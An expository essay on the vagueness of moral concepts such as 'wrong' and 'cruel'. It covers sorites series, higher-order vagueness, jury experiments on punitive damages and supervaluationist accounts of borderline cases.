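# Vague moral concepts and fine-grained ethical judgement by machines

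## What makes a moral concept vague?

Moral words such as "wrong", "cruel" and "harmful" have clear cases, on which English speakers readily agree. They also have cases on which a competent and well-informed speaker hesitates, and nobody can say exactly where the clear cases stop. Philosophers call such words vague, and study their vagueness alongside that of "bald", "tall" and "heap". This vagueness matters in practice because software now sorts acts and messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and has to return some answer even for the unclear cases.

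Tom Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, imagines a neighbourhood with no shared norm about how late a noisy party may run. The noise is fine at 8 pm and wrong at 3 am, but it would be strange if a neighbour had no complaint at 38 seconds past 11.29 pm and a good one a second later. Dougherty uses 11.30 pm as his unclear case, though the unclarity depends more on the missing norm than on the exact hour. If the residents had all agreed that parties may be noisy until midnight and no later, they would have given up their complaints about earlier noise, and a party that stopped at 11.30 would be plainly permissible.

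A word is vague when it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary between what it applies to and what it does not. For example, if neighbours have no agreement about noise, a party that is noisy until midnight is a borderline case of "wrong". The word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the ordinary facts, such as how loud the music is, how thin the walls are and who has to get up at six.

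### The sorites argument

Anyone who accepts this much about the party can be led into a paradox. It goes by the name "sorites", from the Greek for "heap", and historians usually credit its first version to Eubulides, a philosopher of the 4th century BC, who is said to have asked about grains and heaps. Applied to the party, the argument runs:

1. A party that is noisy until 8 pm is permissible.
2. If a party that is noisy until some moment is permissible, then so is an otherwise identical party that is noisy until one second later.
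3. Therefore, a party that is noisy until 3 am is permissible.

Let P(n) be the claim that a party that is noisy until n seconds after 8 pm is permissible. The first premise is P(0), and the second is that P(n) implies P(n + 1) for every n. Applying the second premise 25,200 times, once for each second between 8 pm and 3 am, gives P(25,200), which is false.

The second premise is tolerance, the apparent rule that a tiny difference never changes whether a vague word applies. It is hard to reject, because one more second of music seems far too little to make a permissible party wrong. The rule works equally well in reverse. If a party that ends at 3 am is wrong, so is one that ends a second earlier, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a party ending at 8 pm is wrong too.

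The obvious response is to reject the second premise, but in ordinary logic that means accepting the sharp boundary that seemed absurd to begin with. If P(0) is true and P(25,200) is false, there must be a first number at which P fails, and so a last permissible second. Philosophers have built rival theories of vagueness largely to avoid this dilemma, and they disagree about which step to give up.

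According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), the argument needs a sorites series, which is a row of cases along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Adjacent cases must differ only slightly or not noticeably at all, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. The party example provides such a series only because it varies the hour and keeps the volume, the walls and the neighbours fixed.

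In an informal version of the puzzle, the "forced march", a questioner takes a speaker along the series and demands a verdict at every step. Somewhere between 8 pm and 3 am, the speaker will switch from "permissible" to "wrong". Wherever she switches, she treats two nearly identical parties differently and has no good reason for switching there.

Some philosophers define a vague word as one that gives rise to a sorites argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a good objection to this. Most theorists believe that the argument contains a mistake, even if they disagree about where it lies. If someone found the mistake and convinced everyone, the argument would no longer be puzzling, but "wrong" would be no more precise than before, and the midnight party would be no clearer a case. Giving rise to a sorites argument is therefore better treated as a symptom of vagueness than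 as its definition.

### Five symptoms

Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that moral words show all the standard symptoms of vagueness. He lists five, and "honest" has all of them. Not every philosopher accepts that moral words are vague. Ronald Dworkin, for example, held that legal questions always have determinate answers and later extended this view to ethics.

Honesty comes in degrees but has no exact units. One person can be much more honest than another, yet nobody can say precisely how much more, even with a full count of the lies each has told. Constantinescu calls this imprecise gradability, and his account requires both imprecision and gradability. The phrase "between 100 and 200 cm high" is not vague, even though it describes heights, which come in degrees.

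Next, "honest" has no exact boundary. If we line people up by the number of lies they have told, pretending for simplicity that nothing else matters, no single white lie separates the honest from the rest. So some people in the line are borderline cases, neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. The fourth symptom is tolerance. If Abe has told a few polite lies in a long life and is truthful whenever it counts, one more small lie would not make him dishonest. The fifth is that tolerance leads to a sorites argument. If three small lies leave Abe honest, so do four, and if four do, so do five, and so on until he has told a million lies and still counts as honest.

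A follower of Kant can object to the first step. On Kant's view, the duty not to lie is a perfect duty, one that allows no exceptions, so honesty has an exact limit, and a person stops being honest with the first lie. Constantinescu replies by switching to the word "cruel" rather than disputing this. Causing a barely perceptible pinprick while giving someone an injection is not cruel. Nor, it seems, is causing very slightly more pain than that. Repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that causing agony is not cruel either. The Kantian cannot set the limit at the first pain, as with the first lie, because the first pain is plainly not cruel.

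The reply succeeds against the view that all moral words are sharp, but it leaves open that a few are. Even the Kantian limit, which is set at the first lie, is less exact than it looks, because "lie" has borderline cases of its own, such as the misleading half-truth or the "fine, thanks" of someone who is not fine. Legal limits don't remove the vagueness either. Constantinescu gives the example of material that the law restricts to adults. A viewer may legally watch it from midnight on their eighteenth birthday, but nobody believes that the harm stops at that second.

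The first symptom is the least reliable of the five. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, points out that permissibility does not come in degrees, but "permissible" still has borderline cases. His example, taken from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, is Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. Darryl may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds. The doubt is about whether looking away for that long is wrong at all, not whether it is slightly wrong. A trivial lie may be slightly but clearly wrong, and a borderline case of wrong need not be a minor wrong.

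### Whether "wrong" is vague as well

Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "honest" thick because they both describe and judge an act or a person. Thin words, such as "wrong" and "ought", give a verdict with almost no description of what was done. One might therefore suspect that moral language is vague only because of the descriptive part of thick words, such as the "pain" in "cruel", and that "wrong" by itself is exact.

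Roy Sorensen's blood series, which Constantinescu borrows, suggests that "wrong" can be vague even though it is not a thick word and the quantity involved, volume, can be measured precisely. Drawing 5,000 millilitres of blood from a person for blood tests is definitely wrong, since that is about as much as an adult body holds. If drawing 5,000 is wrong, drawing 4,999 is surely wrong too. After 4,999 such steps, the conclusion is that drawing a single millilitre is wrong, which would make ordinary blood tests wrong.

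Other series have the same form and higher stakes. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, discusses a series from Schoenfield in which someone may not amputate a person's arm to save one other life but may do so to save a billion. There is no obvious number of lives at which the amputation becomes permissible. Constantinescu builds a series for "ought" from a monthly charity donation that starts at £10 and rises by a penny at a time.

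Sud has since raised a complication in *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, which starts with a man called Harry who is borderline bald. Once people have counted Harry's hairs and judged him borderline, they would be confused to go on wondering whether he is really bald. Regina, by contrast, has promised to attend a friend's party and meets a stranger on the way who needs help. If the need is trifling, she should keep her promise, and if it is grave, she should stay and help. Between these extremes, she may know every relevant fact and still be unsure. But she can sensibly go on asking what she ought to do, and can wonder years later whether she got it right. Sud calls her situation "quasi-borderline" because it falls in the middle of a sorites series, as a borderline case would, but leaves the question open.

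The contrast casts doubt on whether a person faced with the midnight party may dismiss the question as merely verbal, as she might with Harry's hair. It probably does not show that "ought" and "wrong" are precise, because in Regina's case "ought" still neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and no exact degree of need marks the change. The contrast also rests on how the cases strike people who think about them, which is soft evidence, although Sud can cite several other philosophers who have noticed something similar.

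### One quantity or a cluster of features

Each series so far varies a single quantity (seconds, lies, millilitres or lives). *Vague Value* (Dougherty, 2013) describes the general pattern. A morally relevant factor comes in degrees, a threshold on that factor decides whether the moral word applies, and no precise degree seems to mark the threshold. For instance, a person may save a friend at the expense of a few strangers but not of very many, and thirteen might be a borderline number. Similarly, a promise to be at a restaurant by 7 pm may require someone to pay for a taxi, but not if the fare is too high, and there seems to be no exact fare, to the cent, at which the duty ends.

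A concept can also be vague because it combines several features. Suppose that a morally responsible agent is someone who is rational, governs herself and can act on moral considerations. A person with all three capacities is a clear case. A person with only two may be a borderline case because nothing in the concept settles how many are enough, rather than because of where she falls on a scale.

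When vagueness comes from one quantity, people can put the cases in order and agree on a cut-off, even an arbitrary one, as the residents do when they settle on midnight. When it comes from a cluster of features, they first have to decide how to weigh the features against one another. Someone who reasons well but has little self-control and someone with the opposite profile, for example, do not fall on a single scale. Dougherty returns to this example in a handbook chapter, *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, and adds that comparisons such as "the better artist" may be vague too.

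In practice, the two sources occur together. Rationality and self-control come in degrees, so each member of the cluster has its own borderline cases. The party example holds everything but the hour fixed, but actual parties also differ in how loud they are, what day they fall on, and whether the neighbours are students or have a newborn.

### What vagueness is easily confused with

In everyday speech, "vague" often just means "uninformative". Someone who admits to doing "something wrong" last night has told her friends very little, but what she did may be a clear case of wrongdoing. This lack of detail is called generality. The word "child" is general because it covers both girls and boys, but that doesn't make a girl a borderline child.

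"Child" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a young person or anybody's offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives an argument that switches between these senses: no child should work, every person is a child of someone, so no one should work. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying that she means young people, but the word is still vague, because it is as unclear as before whether a seventeen-year-old is a child. Merely intending "child" to mean "under eighteen" does not give the word that meaning.

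Missing facts produce a different kind of doubt. Gamester does not know how much cash is in his wallet, but he is confident that the amount is not vague, and he could open the wallet and count. Some cases look borderline only until someone uses a better method of inquiry. A boy seen from across a room may seem neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese, and a calculation from his height and weight may settle the question. The encyclopedia entry calls such cases relative borderline cases and reserves "absolute" for those that no possible method of inquiry could settle. The midnight party is meant to be an absolute borderline case. A neighbour who merely does not know when the music stopped is missing a fact that has an ordinary answer.

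Moral uncertainty is harder to distinguish from vagueness. A person may know everything about how a farm treats its pigs and still doubt whether it is wrong to eat them, while feeling sure that the question has an answer. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes cases in which an agent ought to do something but cannot know what from cases in which it is indeterminate what she ought to do. Not everyone would count the midnight party as indeterminate. Samuel Clarke, lecturing in 1704–5, compared right and wrong to two colours that shade into each other so gradually that even a skilful eye cannot find the border. Dougherty reads him as holding that the border nevertheless exists, which would make our doubt about borderline cases a form of ignorance.

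Lastly, there are concepts whose proper use people permanently dispute, often called essentially contested concepts. Two colleagues may argue all their lives about whether just pay rewards effort or meets need. Each has a settled view of what justice is, and they clash over cases that each of them finds clear. Two neighbours who hesitate at midnight can agree completely about what makes a party wrong. (A word may also work without trouble until some unforeseen case arrives that its use so far does not decide; philosophers of law call that possibility open texture.)

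### Vagueness about the borderline cases

The evening of the party does not divide neatly into clearly permissible, borderline and clearly wrong parts, because there is no sharp line between the clear cases and the borderline cases. This is called higher-order vagueness. A party that is noisy until 8 pm is clearly permissible, and one more second of noise does not seem enough to make a clearly permissible party unclear. This is the sorites argument again, with "clearly permissible" in place of "permissible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of twilight, which lies between day and night. People are as unsure when twilight begins as they are when night begins.

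Adding a middle category is a problematic way to deal with vagueness, because each added category requires another line. A judge who may answer "permissible", "borderline" or "wrong" has to find two lines instead of one, and neither is any easier to place than the original.

Several philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They observe that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Defenders reply that speakers don't string together repeated uses of "million" or "know" either, because the results are confusing, but that the results still mean something. This seems a fair answer to that observation, since what people leave unsaid is weak evidence about where their concepts have boundaries. "Borderline" also fits into a sorites argument as easily as "bald".

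A cluster concept like moral responsibility is mostly a theoretical exception, because the three capacities for moral responsibility come in degrees. If each capacity were simply present or absent, the borderline cases would be exactly the people with two of them, and that group would have a sharp boundary. Sud allows for something like this when he notes that having borderline cases may not be enough to make a concept vague, since vagueness might also require a sorites series.

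Whatever the outcome of that debate, it is hard to avoid Dougherty's practical conclusion that people will often be unable to tell whether a case is borderline or has a definite answer they have missed. Their own interests make this harder, since the host enjoying the party at a quarter to one has a motive to judge it borderline, and the neighbour with an early shift has a motive to judge it wrong.

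## Why do people disagree more as moral questions get finer?

Nearly all neighbours would agree that a party may be noisy at 8 pm but not at 3 am. They agree less as the questions get finer, which can happen in several ways. They may have to rate how wrong a noisy party is on a scale from 0 to 100, judge a party that stops at 11.50 pm and then one that stops at 11.55, or work out what "be considerate to your neighbours", a principle they all accept, requires of a host on New Year's Eve.

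Each of these questions is fine in a different respect. The grain of the scale is the number of verdicts a judge can choose from, which can range from two to a hundred or more. The grain of the cases is how much the cases she must tell apart differ. The grain of the principle is how far people have spelled out a general principle for particular circumstances. Agreement tends to fall as any of these gets finer, but for different reasons. A finer scale can lower agreement even between people who have no moral disagreement.

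### More verdicts to choose from

Suppose two judges rate a long list of acts by how wrong they are. To make the arithmetic possible, assume that each act has a true position between 0 and 100 and that the acts are spread evenly over this range. Each rating misses the true position by a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of the ratings fall within 5 points of the truth. The judges' errors are independent, and neither judge is harsher than the other.

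If the judges can only say "acceptable" or "wrong", with the cut-off at 50, they disagree when 50 falls between their two readings. The difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points, and its average size is 7.1 × √(2/π), or about 5.6 points. The acts are spread evenly over 100 points, so the cut-off falls in this gap, and the judges disagree, in about 6% of cases.

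Now let them choose from ten verdicts, each covering ten points. There is a boundary every ten points, so a gap of four points between the readings has a four in ten chance of containing one, and a gap of ten or more always contains one. Averaged over gaps of every size, the judges differ in about half of all cases. With a hundred verdicts, they agree only if both readings fall within the same one-point band. That happens in about 6% of cases, so they now differ in over 90%. (Readings that run off either end of the scale change these figures slightly.)

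The true positions have a variance of 100²/12, or about 833, and each judge's errors add 25, so the correlation between their readings is 833/(833 + 25), or about 0.97. In about 84% of cases the readings are less than ten points apart. If we counted only identical verdicts, agreement would appear to have fallen from 94% to about 6%, although neither judge's readings had changed. A loss of exact agreement is therefore not enough to show moral disagreement.

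Correlation can also overstate agreement. If one judge added 20 points to every reading, the correlation would stay at 0.97, but she would condemn many acts that the other accepted. To measure agreement, a researcher needs to check both whether people rank the cases the same way and whether one of them is consistently harsher.

### The punitive damages experiments

Real people are less tidy than these judges, and they may also use a scale differently from one another. American juries are a good test because they sometimes have to express a moral judgement in dollars, as punitive damages. A defendant must pay these on top of compensation, as a punishment and as a warning to others.

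*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports an experiment on punitive damages. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment in plainer terms for lawyers. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten short accounts of a customer who sued a firm over an injury. The accounts came in 28 versions, because the researchers varied the size of the firm and, in four of the ten stories, the severity of the harm. Participants had to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and another rated how severely the firm should be punished, both from 0 to 6. A third group set the punitive damages in dollars.

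Men and women, rich and poor, and Black, white and Hispanic participants all put the cases in almost the same order when the researchers averaged the punishment ratings within each group, with a median correlation of 0.99. Women were harsher than men by about 0.4 of a point on the punishment scale, a kind of difference that correlation doesn't measure.

To estimate how juries would behave, the researchers drew twelve answers at random for each case, took the median as the verdict, and then repeated the process with new draws. Two such sets of verdicts correlated at 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only at 0.42 for dollar awards. In one version of a case against a large firm, the median simulated award was $2 million, and 95% of the awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. With 30-member juries, the correlation for dollar awards rose to 0.80.

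Sunstein and colleagues explain the difference by what psychologists call scaling without a modulus. A modulus is a reference point, such as a noise that listeners are told to call 5 and rate other noises against. Without one, a listener may call a noise 200 while another calls it 10. If the first listener then calls a louder noise 500, the second will tend to call it 25. They agree that the new noise is two and a half times as loud, even though their numbers differ. Jurors also lack a modulus, since nothing tells them how many dollars stand for "very bad".

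The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using a finer scale. Dollars allow far more verdicts than a scale from 0 to 6, but they also have no upper limit and no labels. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a description at each end, people might have given few identical ratings and still ranked the cases in much the same order.

There is also evidence that people's dollar awards agreed more than the 0.42 suggests. *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, a follow-up paper by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, gives figures for the Texans who judged a case against a large firm before seeing any others. Differences between the cases accounted for 40% of the variation in their punishment ratings but only 3% of the variation in their dollar awards. When the researchers took the logarithms of the awards, the 3% rose to 46%. Logarithms treat a rise from $100,000 to $1 million as equal to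 a rise from $1 million to $10 million, so a few enormous awards no longer account for most of the variation. On this scale, the awards distinguished the cases about as well as the ratings did.

Sunstein and colleagues reply to a similar point about real jury awards by saying that defendants pay and plaintiffs receive dollars, not log dollars. This is a good reply for a firm facing a lawsuit, but it does not help anyone infer moral disagreement from the awards.

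### How much agreement did the ratings show?

The claim that people shared their moral judgements is also somewhat overstated. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that collected the team's studies, the law professor Neal Feigenson (2003) notes that the rankings of individual participants correlated only at about 0.50 to 0.60. The figure of 0.99 is for group averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals.

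A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the average ratings of two groups of n people should correlate at nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.5 and groups of 50, that is 0.98, close to the 0.974 correlation between Texan men and women. The group figures are good evidence that men and women, and rich and poor, order these cases similarly, but they do not show that individual Texans agree closely with each other. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that individuals within each group varied considerably.

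Feigenson nevertheless considers 0.50 to 0.60 quite high for such a mixed set of cases, which included airbags, drug side effects and an assault in a car park. His own students agreed much less when he asked them to rank eight cases of emotional distress. He also doubts that 0.42 is as weak as the researchers claim, since scores on the American law school admission test predict first-year grades about equally well.

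He also complains that a short scale with fixed ends raises the agreement one should expect from the outset. This is less convincing as an objection to the correlations, because two people who rated cases at random from 0 to 6 would often choose the same number, but their ratings would not correlate. A short scale does help in a different way, by ruling out extreme answers like "fifty million".

### What deliberation did

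Schkade and colleagues tested whether jurors who talk to each other settle on a common standard. They recruited 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Each jury watched a video of one of fifteen injury cases and read the same material. The jurors first wrote down their own judgements and then had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous verdict. Every jury did this twice for the same case, once in dollars and once on a punishment scale from 0 to 8. The analysis covers the 401 juries that reached both verdicts.

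Deliberation made the dollar awards less predictable. The juries' awards had a standard deviation of about $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the medians of the amounts their members had written down beforehand. Verdicts from different sets of juries correlated at 0.69 on the punishment scale and at 0.24 in dollars. Even juries that agreed on the same punishment rating awarded very different amounts. Among those that settled on a 4 ("substantial"), the middle 80% of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, and one jury awarded $100 million.

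Most of the extra spread came from a general rise in the awards, not from random turns in the discussion. In the five cases with the highest awards, juries gave about five times as much as individuals, while in the five lowest cases they gave about the same. The punishment ratings also moved apart, falling in mild cases and rising in serious ones. Psychologists call this group polarisation. They attribute it partly to people adjusting their views once they learn what the others think, and partly to groups that lean one way hearing mostly arguments for that side.

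*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an extreme case in which jurors privately chose sums between $200,000 and $10 million, then agreed on $50 million. It reports that 27% of dollar verdicts matched or exceeded the highest sum any juror on that jury had privately chosen, while the earlier working paper reports 21%. Either way, the median juror's figure is a poor predictor of what a jury will award after deliberating.

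The Arizona study also reproduced the main Texan results. Ten of its cases were fuller versions of cases from the earlier study, and the two populations ranked these ten almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.90 for punishment and 0.98 for dollars. However, the same team ran both studies, and both concern injuries to customers, employees and the like. The researchers leave open whether people would agree as much about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. Exxon paid for both studies, and large firms have an interest in evidence against jury awards, although the researchers state that the company bears no responsibility for their analysis.

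### Cases that lie closer together

People can disagree more about finer cases even if the scale has only two verdicts. Suppose that one neighbour accepts a noisy party until 11.45 pm and another accepts it until 12.15 am. Both hear the same music and know the same facts. If they judge eight parties that end on the hour, from 8 pm to 3 am, they disagree about only the one that ends at midnight. If they judge thirteen parties that end at five-minute intervals from 11.30 pm to 12.30 am, they disagree about six. Their cut-offs are the same in both cases, but more of the parties in the second set end between them.

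Errors in the judges' readings also cause more disagreement among close cases. If the two judges with errors of about 5 points see only acts whose true positions lie between 45 and 55, they give different verdicts in about 41% of cases instead of 6%, even though the cut-off is still 50 and their readings are as accurate as before. The correlation between their readings drops from 0.97 to 0.25 because the acts differ so little that most of the remaining variation is error.

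These two causes of disagreement have different remedies. Better information or several readings of the same case will reduce errors, but they won't help the two neighbours, who could measure the volume to the decibel and still place the cut-off half an hour apart. A convention, such as a rule that parties stop at midnight, would help them.

Two reasonable people may place the cut-off differently because a borderline case, as Constantinescu describes it, offers strong reasons both for applying the word and for withholding it. This conflict may leave one person ambivalent, or lead two people to disagree. His example is Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised to spend Saturday with his family when an unstable patient calls and threatens to do "something stupid". It is clearly permissible for Abe to leave for an hour, but not to stay away all day, partly because other therapists could take over.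 Somewhere between those lengths of time, the promise and the patient's need are nearly balanced.

Near that point, a very small difference in how people weigh the reasons is enough to reverse the verdict. People don't weigh reasons in exact numbers, but suppose Abe gives the patient's need a weight of 51 and the promise 49, while his wife does the reverse. They recognise the same reasons and weigh them almost identically, yet reach opposite conclusions about whether he may stay another hour. For the first hour, the weights might be 80 and 20, and a shift of two points wouldn't change the verdict. So we should expect even people who agree about nearly everything in ethics to disagree on cases near that point.

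How cases are presented also affects how well people tell them apart. The Texan participants judged one case on its own before they saw the other nine. Sunstein and colleagues found that people tended to place a case nearer the middle of the scale when they saw it alone. When they could compare it with others, they rated serious cases as more serious and mild ones as milder. The effect was modest compared with that of the dollar scale, but it suggests that some trouble with fine distinctions comes from having nothing to compare a case with, which is usually the situation of real jurors.

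### Principles that people spell out

General principles often attract wide agreement because they leave hard choices open. Everyone on a street can accept "be considerate to your neighbours", but they may disagree about what it requires when a couple want to hold their wedding party at home and the nurse next door has to get up at five. Some may think the couple should stop the music at ten, and others that the nurse should put up with one bad night. The principle does not specify how to weigh a celebration against lost sleep, so people with different answers can all agree to it.

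Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreements" for agreements people reach without fully settling what justifies them or how they apply. People may accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it means in particular cases, as when they agree that murder is wrong but are deeply divided about abortion. Sunstein also stresses the reverse, in which people agree about a particular case but hold different theories of why the verdict is right. Two neighbours may both condemn a 3 am party, one because of the total suffering it causes and the other because the host has broken a duty. Going into detail can therefore unite people when it lets them set aside a theoretical dispute, although it divides them when it exposes a trade-off.

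Punitive damages have two aims that can call for different amounts. A standard jury instruction gives these aims as punishing the wrongdoer and deterring others, and few people would object to either. According to economists, deterrence requires total damages equal to the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer will have to pay. If the harm is $200,000 and victims succeed in half of all cases, the total should be $400,000, of which $200,000 is punitive. If victims always succeed, the punitive part should be zero, however badly the defendant behaved.

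Most people do not accept that penalties should depend on the chance of detection. Sunstein describes an experiment in which different people read the same case with different probabilities of detection, and the probability did not affect the damages they chose. In a second experiment, a strong majority rejected both decisions to lower penalties because detection was likely and decisions to raise them because it was unlikely. He concludes that participants cared about deterrence, but not in the economists' sense. They wanted the punishment to match the wrong.

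The defendant's wealth causes a similar split. In the Texas study, the size of the firm had no significant effect on ratings of outrage or punishment, but the average award was about $1,010,000 against large firms and $526,000 against medium ones. Participants seem to have thought that a rich firm must pay more to be punished equally. On the standard economic view of deterrence, the firm's wealth is irrelevant. This is a moral disagreement about what punishment is for, and changing the scale would not remove it.

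American judges have faced the same problem in law. In a 1996 Supreme Court case, a man named Gore had bought a new BMW without being told that it had been repainted, and an Alabama jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. The Court held that the punitive damages were excessive. Justice Breyer agreed, objecting mainly that the legal standards were too vague to restrain a jury.

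Sunstein and colleagues share his worry about arbitrary awards but see a different cause. They think general instructions can produce predictable answers if people answer on a suitable scale, and detailed instructions will fail if people must answer in dollars. The agreement in their ratings supports the first claim. The second is more of an inference, because the Texas experiment varied the cases and the questions but not the level of detail in the instructions. More precise instructions would also have had to say whether deterrence or desert comes first, which people disagree about.

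### Does vagueness explain moral disagreement?

Some philosophers use borderline cases to explain moral disagreement in general. Moral realists, in a broad sense of the term, hold that some moral judgements are true because they represent moral facts. Their critics ask why intelligent, well-informed people still disagree if there are such facts to find. Realists usually answer that people may disagree about ordinary facts, such as whether capital punishment deters murder, or that self-interest and ideology may distort their judgement. Some add that the disputed question may be vague.

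Samuel Clarke compared right and wrong to two colours that shade into each other. Dougherty recounts that Clarke thought the fitness of certain actions so evident that only "the extremest stupidity of mind", corruption or perversity could make anyone doubt it. He therefore needed another way to explain how sensible and decent people could get a moral question wrong, and the comparison with colours let him say that one party to the dispute had misplaced the border. But Clarke also thought such borderline cases were very rare, so he could not have used them to explain widespread disagreement.

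Russ Shafer-Landau goes further. In a passage that Constantinescu quotes, he argues that some disputes have no uniquely correct verdict, which would explain why even ideal judges fail to converge. Derek Parfit similarly suggested that there may sometimes be no answer to whether an act is wrong, just as there may be no answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. People who argue about such an act may be mistakenly assuming that it must either be wrong or not be wrong, and they might often stop disagreeing if they dropped that assumption.

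Shafer-Landau himself discusses a difficulty with using vagueness to explain moral disagreement. If a case is borderline, well-informed people ought to notice that and say so. Dougherty gives the example of Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. Two people might briefly disagree about whether Cornelius is still a kitten, but they would soon agree that he is a borderline case and talk about something else. By the same reasoning, vagueness should end moral arguments rather than prolong them.

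Some realists accept the point and answer it by distinguishing disagreement from a mere failure to agree. Two people disagree about the midnight party if one judges it wrong and the other judges it not wrong. They merely fail to agree if they do not converge on either verdict, as can happen when both think the case is borderline. So ideal judges might never agree on "wrong" or "not wrong" and still never contradict each other.

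The reply is coherent, but it concedes a lot. The critics wanted to know why people contradict each other, as they do when the host says the party is fine and the neighbour says it is wrong. To explain their disagreement, the realist has to add Parfit's claim that both are mistaken in thinking there is a verdict to defend. That is believable for a party at midnight, but much harder to believe of two people who have thought about abortion for years and feel no hesitation.

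Higher-order vagueness lets the realist explain a little more of the disagreement. There is no sharp line between borderline and clear cases, so informed people may disagree about which cases are borderline. One neighbour may call the party clearly wrong at twenty to one and the other may call it borderline, even if neither has overlooked anything. Sud also points out that Regina can sensibly go on asking what she ought to do, which suggests that people will give up a moral question less readily than the question about Cornelius. These points explain why some disputes continue after people discover that the case is close, but not why two people would put the same case at opposite ends of the scale.

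The two sources of disagreement should also produce different patterns. If vagueness is responsible, disputes should be most common in the middle of a series of cases, where individuals should also hesitate, and rarer towards its ends. If people hold conflicting principles, confident people should appear on both sides, including in cases that each side finds clear. The punitive damages ratings can't be used to distinguish the two, because a 3 out of 6 means moderate punishment, not doubt about whether punishment is due. Surveys that offer a middle answer work better because they can reveal agreement that a forced choice hides.

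A single dispute can involve both vagueness and disagreement about clear cases. Dougherty imagines a zygote that develops in an artificial incubator and asks when its moral status rises above that of a cat. Two people who think that moral status grows gradually may differ by some weeks, and vagueness explains their difference well. Someone who believes that full moral status begins at conception disagrees with both of them about the single cell on the first day, which all three consider a clear case.

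## Does a borderline moral case have a right answer?

Suppose the party is still loud at 12.30 am. The two neighbours have measured the volume, asked who has to get up early and agreed on every other ordinary fact, yet they cannot tell whether the noise is wrong. Whether they have anything left to find out depends on the source of the vagueness in "wrong", which philosophers usually locate in our knowledge, our language or the moral facts themselves.

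### Ignorance, language or the facts

On the epistemic account, there is a sharp line, but it is hidden. Noise becomes wrong at an exact instant, perhaps 14 seconds past 12.07, and the neighbours hesitate because nobody can know which instant it is. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) quotes Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the account, on why nobody can know. Suppose that being bald is having fewer than 3,832 hairs. English speakers could easily have used "bald" a little differently, so that the limit was 3,831. Someone who guessed 3,832 would probably still have guessed 3,832 and been wrong, so even a correct guess is too lucky to count as knowledge.

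On the semantic account, "wrong" has no hidden line because people's use of the word has not settled one. The neighbours' usage rules out 8 pm and 3 am as cut-offs but leaves many times in between. Each remaining cut-off gives a precisification, an admissible way of making the word exact. Sud labels the resulting properties wrong1, wrong2 and so on. The party at 12.30 has some of these properties and lacks others, and nothing determines which one "wrong" stands for. According to Sud, most philosophers accept an account of this kind for "bald".

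On the ontic account, the moral facts themselves are unsettled, no matter how carefully people speak or how much they know. Schoenfield takes a test for this from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes. The vagueness is ontic if "wrong" would still have borderline cases for omniscient speakers of a perfect language, one with exactly the predicates needed to describe fundamental reality completely and accurately.

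### What is true on every cut-off

The semantic account needs a rule for when a sentence containing a vague word is true. The best-known rule, supervaluation, depends on whether the sentence is true on each precisification. A sentence that is true on every precisification is "super-true", and one that is false on every precisification is "super-false". Many supervaluationists identify truth with super-truth, so a sentence that is true on some precisifications and false on others is neither true nor false.

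To keep the example small, assume that there are only three admissible cut-offs and that noise is wrong from the cut-off onwards.

| Sentence | 11 pm | Midnight | 1 am | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 10 pm is wrong | False | False | False | Super-false |
| Noise at 12.30 am is wrong | True | True | False | Neither |
| If noise at 12.30 am is wrong, so is noise at 12.45 am | True | True | True | Super-true |
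| Noise at 12.30 am is either wrong or not wrong | True | True | True | Super-true |
| Noise becomes wrong at midnight | False | True | False | Neither |
| There is a time at which noise becomes wrong | True | True | True | Super-true |

On this method, a sentence is true only if it is true on every cut-off. "Noise at 12.30 is wrong" is true on two cut-offs out of three, but that does not make it two-thirds true, as it might be on a theory of degrees of truth. The method also preserves connections between borderline cases. Nobody can say outright that noise at 12.30 is wrong, or that noise at 12.45 is, but it is still true that if the earlier noise is wrong, so is the later noise.

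Supervaluation also answers the sorites argument. Tolerance, the rule that one more second never makes a permissible party wrong, is super-false, because on every cut-off some second makes the difference. But no single second makes the difference on all of them, so anyone who tries to name a counterexample will fail, which helps explain why tolerance seems so plausible.

Critics object to the last row of the table. For the supervaluationist, it is true that noise becomes wrong at some time, but no sentence that names a particular time is true. Normally, if there is a spy in the office, some particular person is the spy. Similarly, the supervaluationist counts "either wrong or not wrong" as true of a borderline case, although neither half is true. Critics think she has accepted the sharp boundary she set out to avoid and then refused to say where it is.

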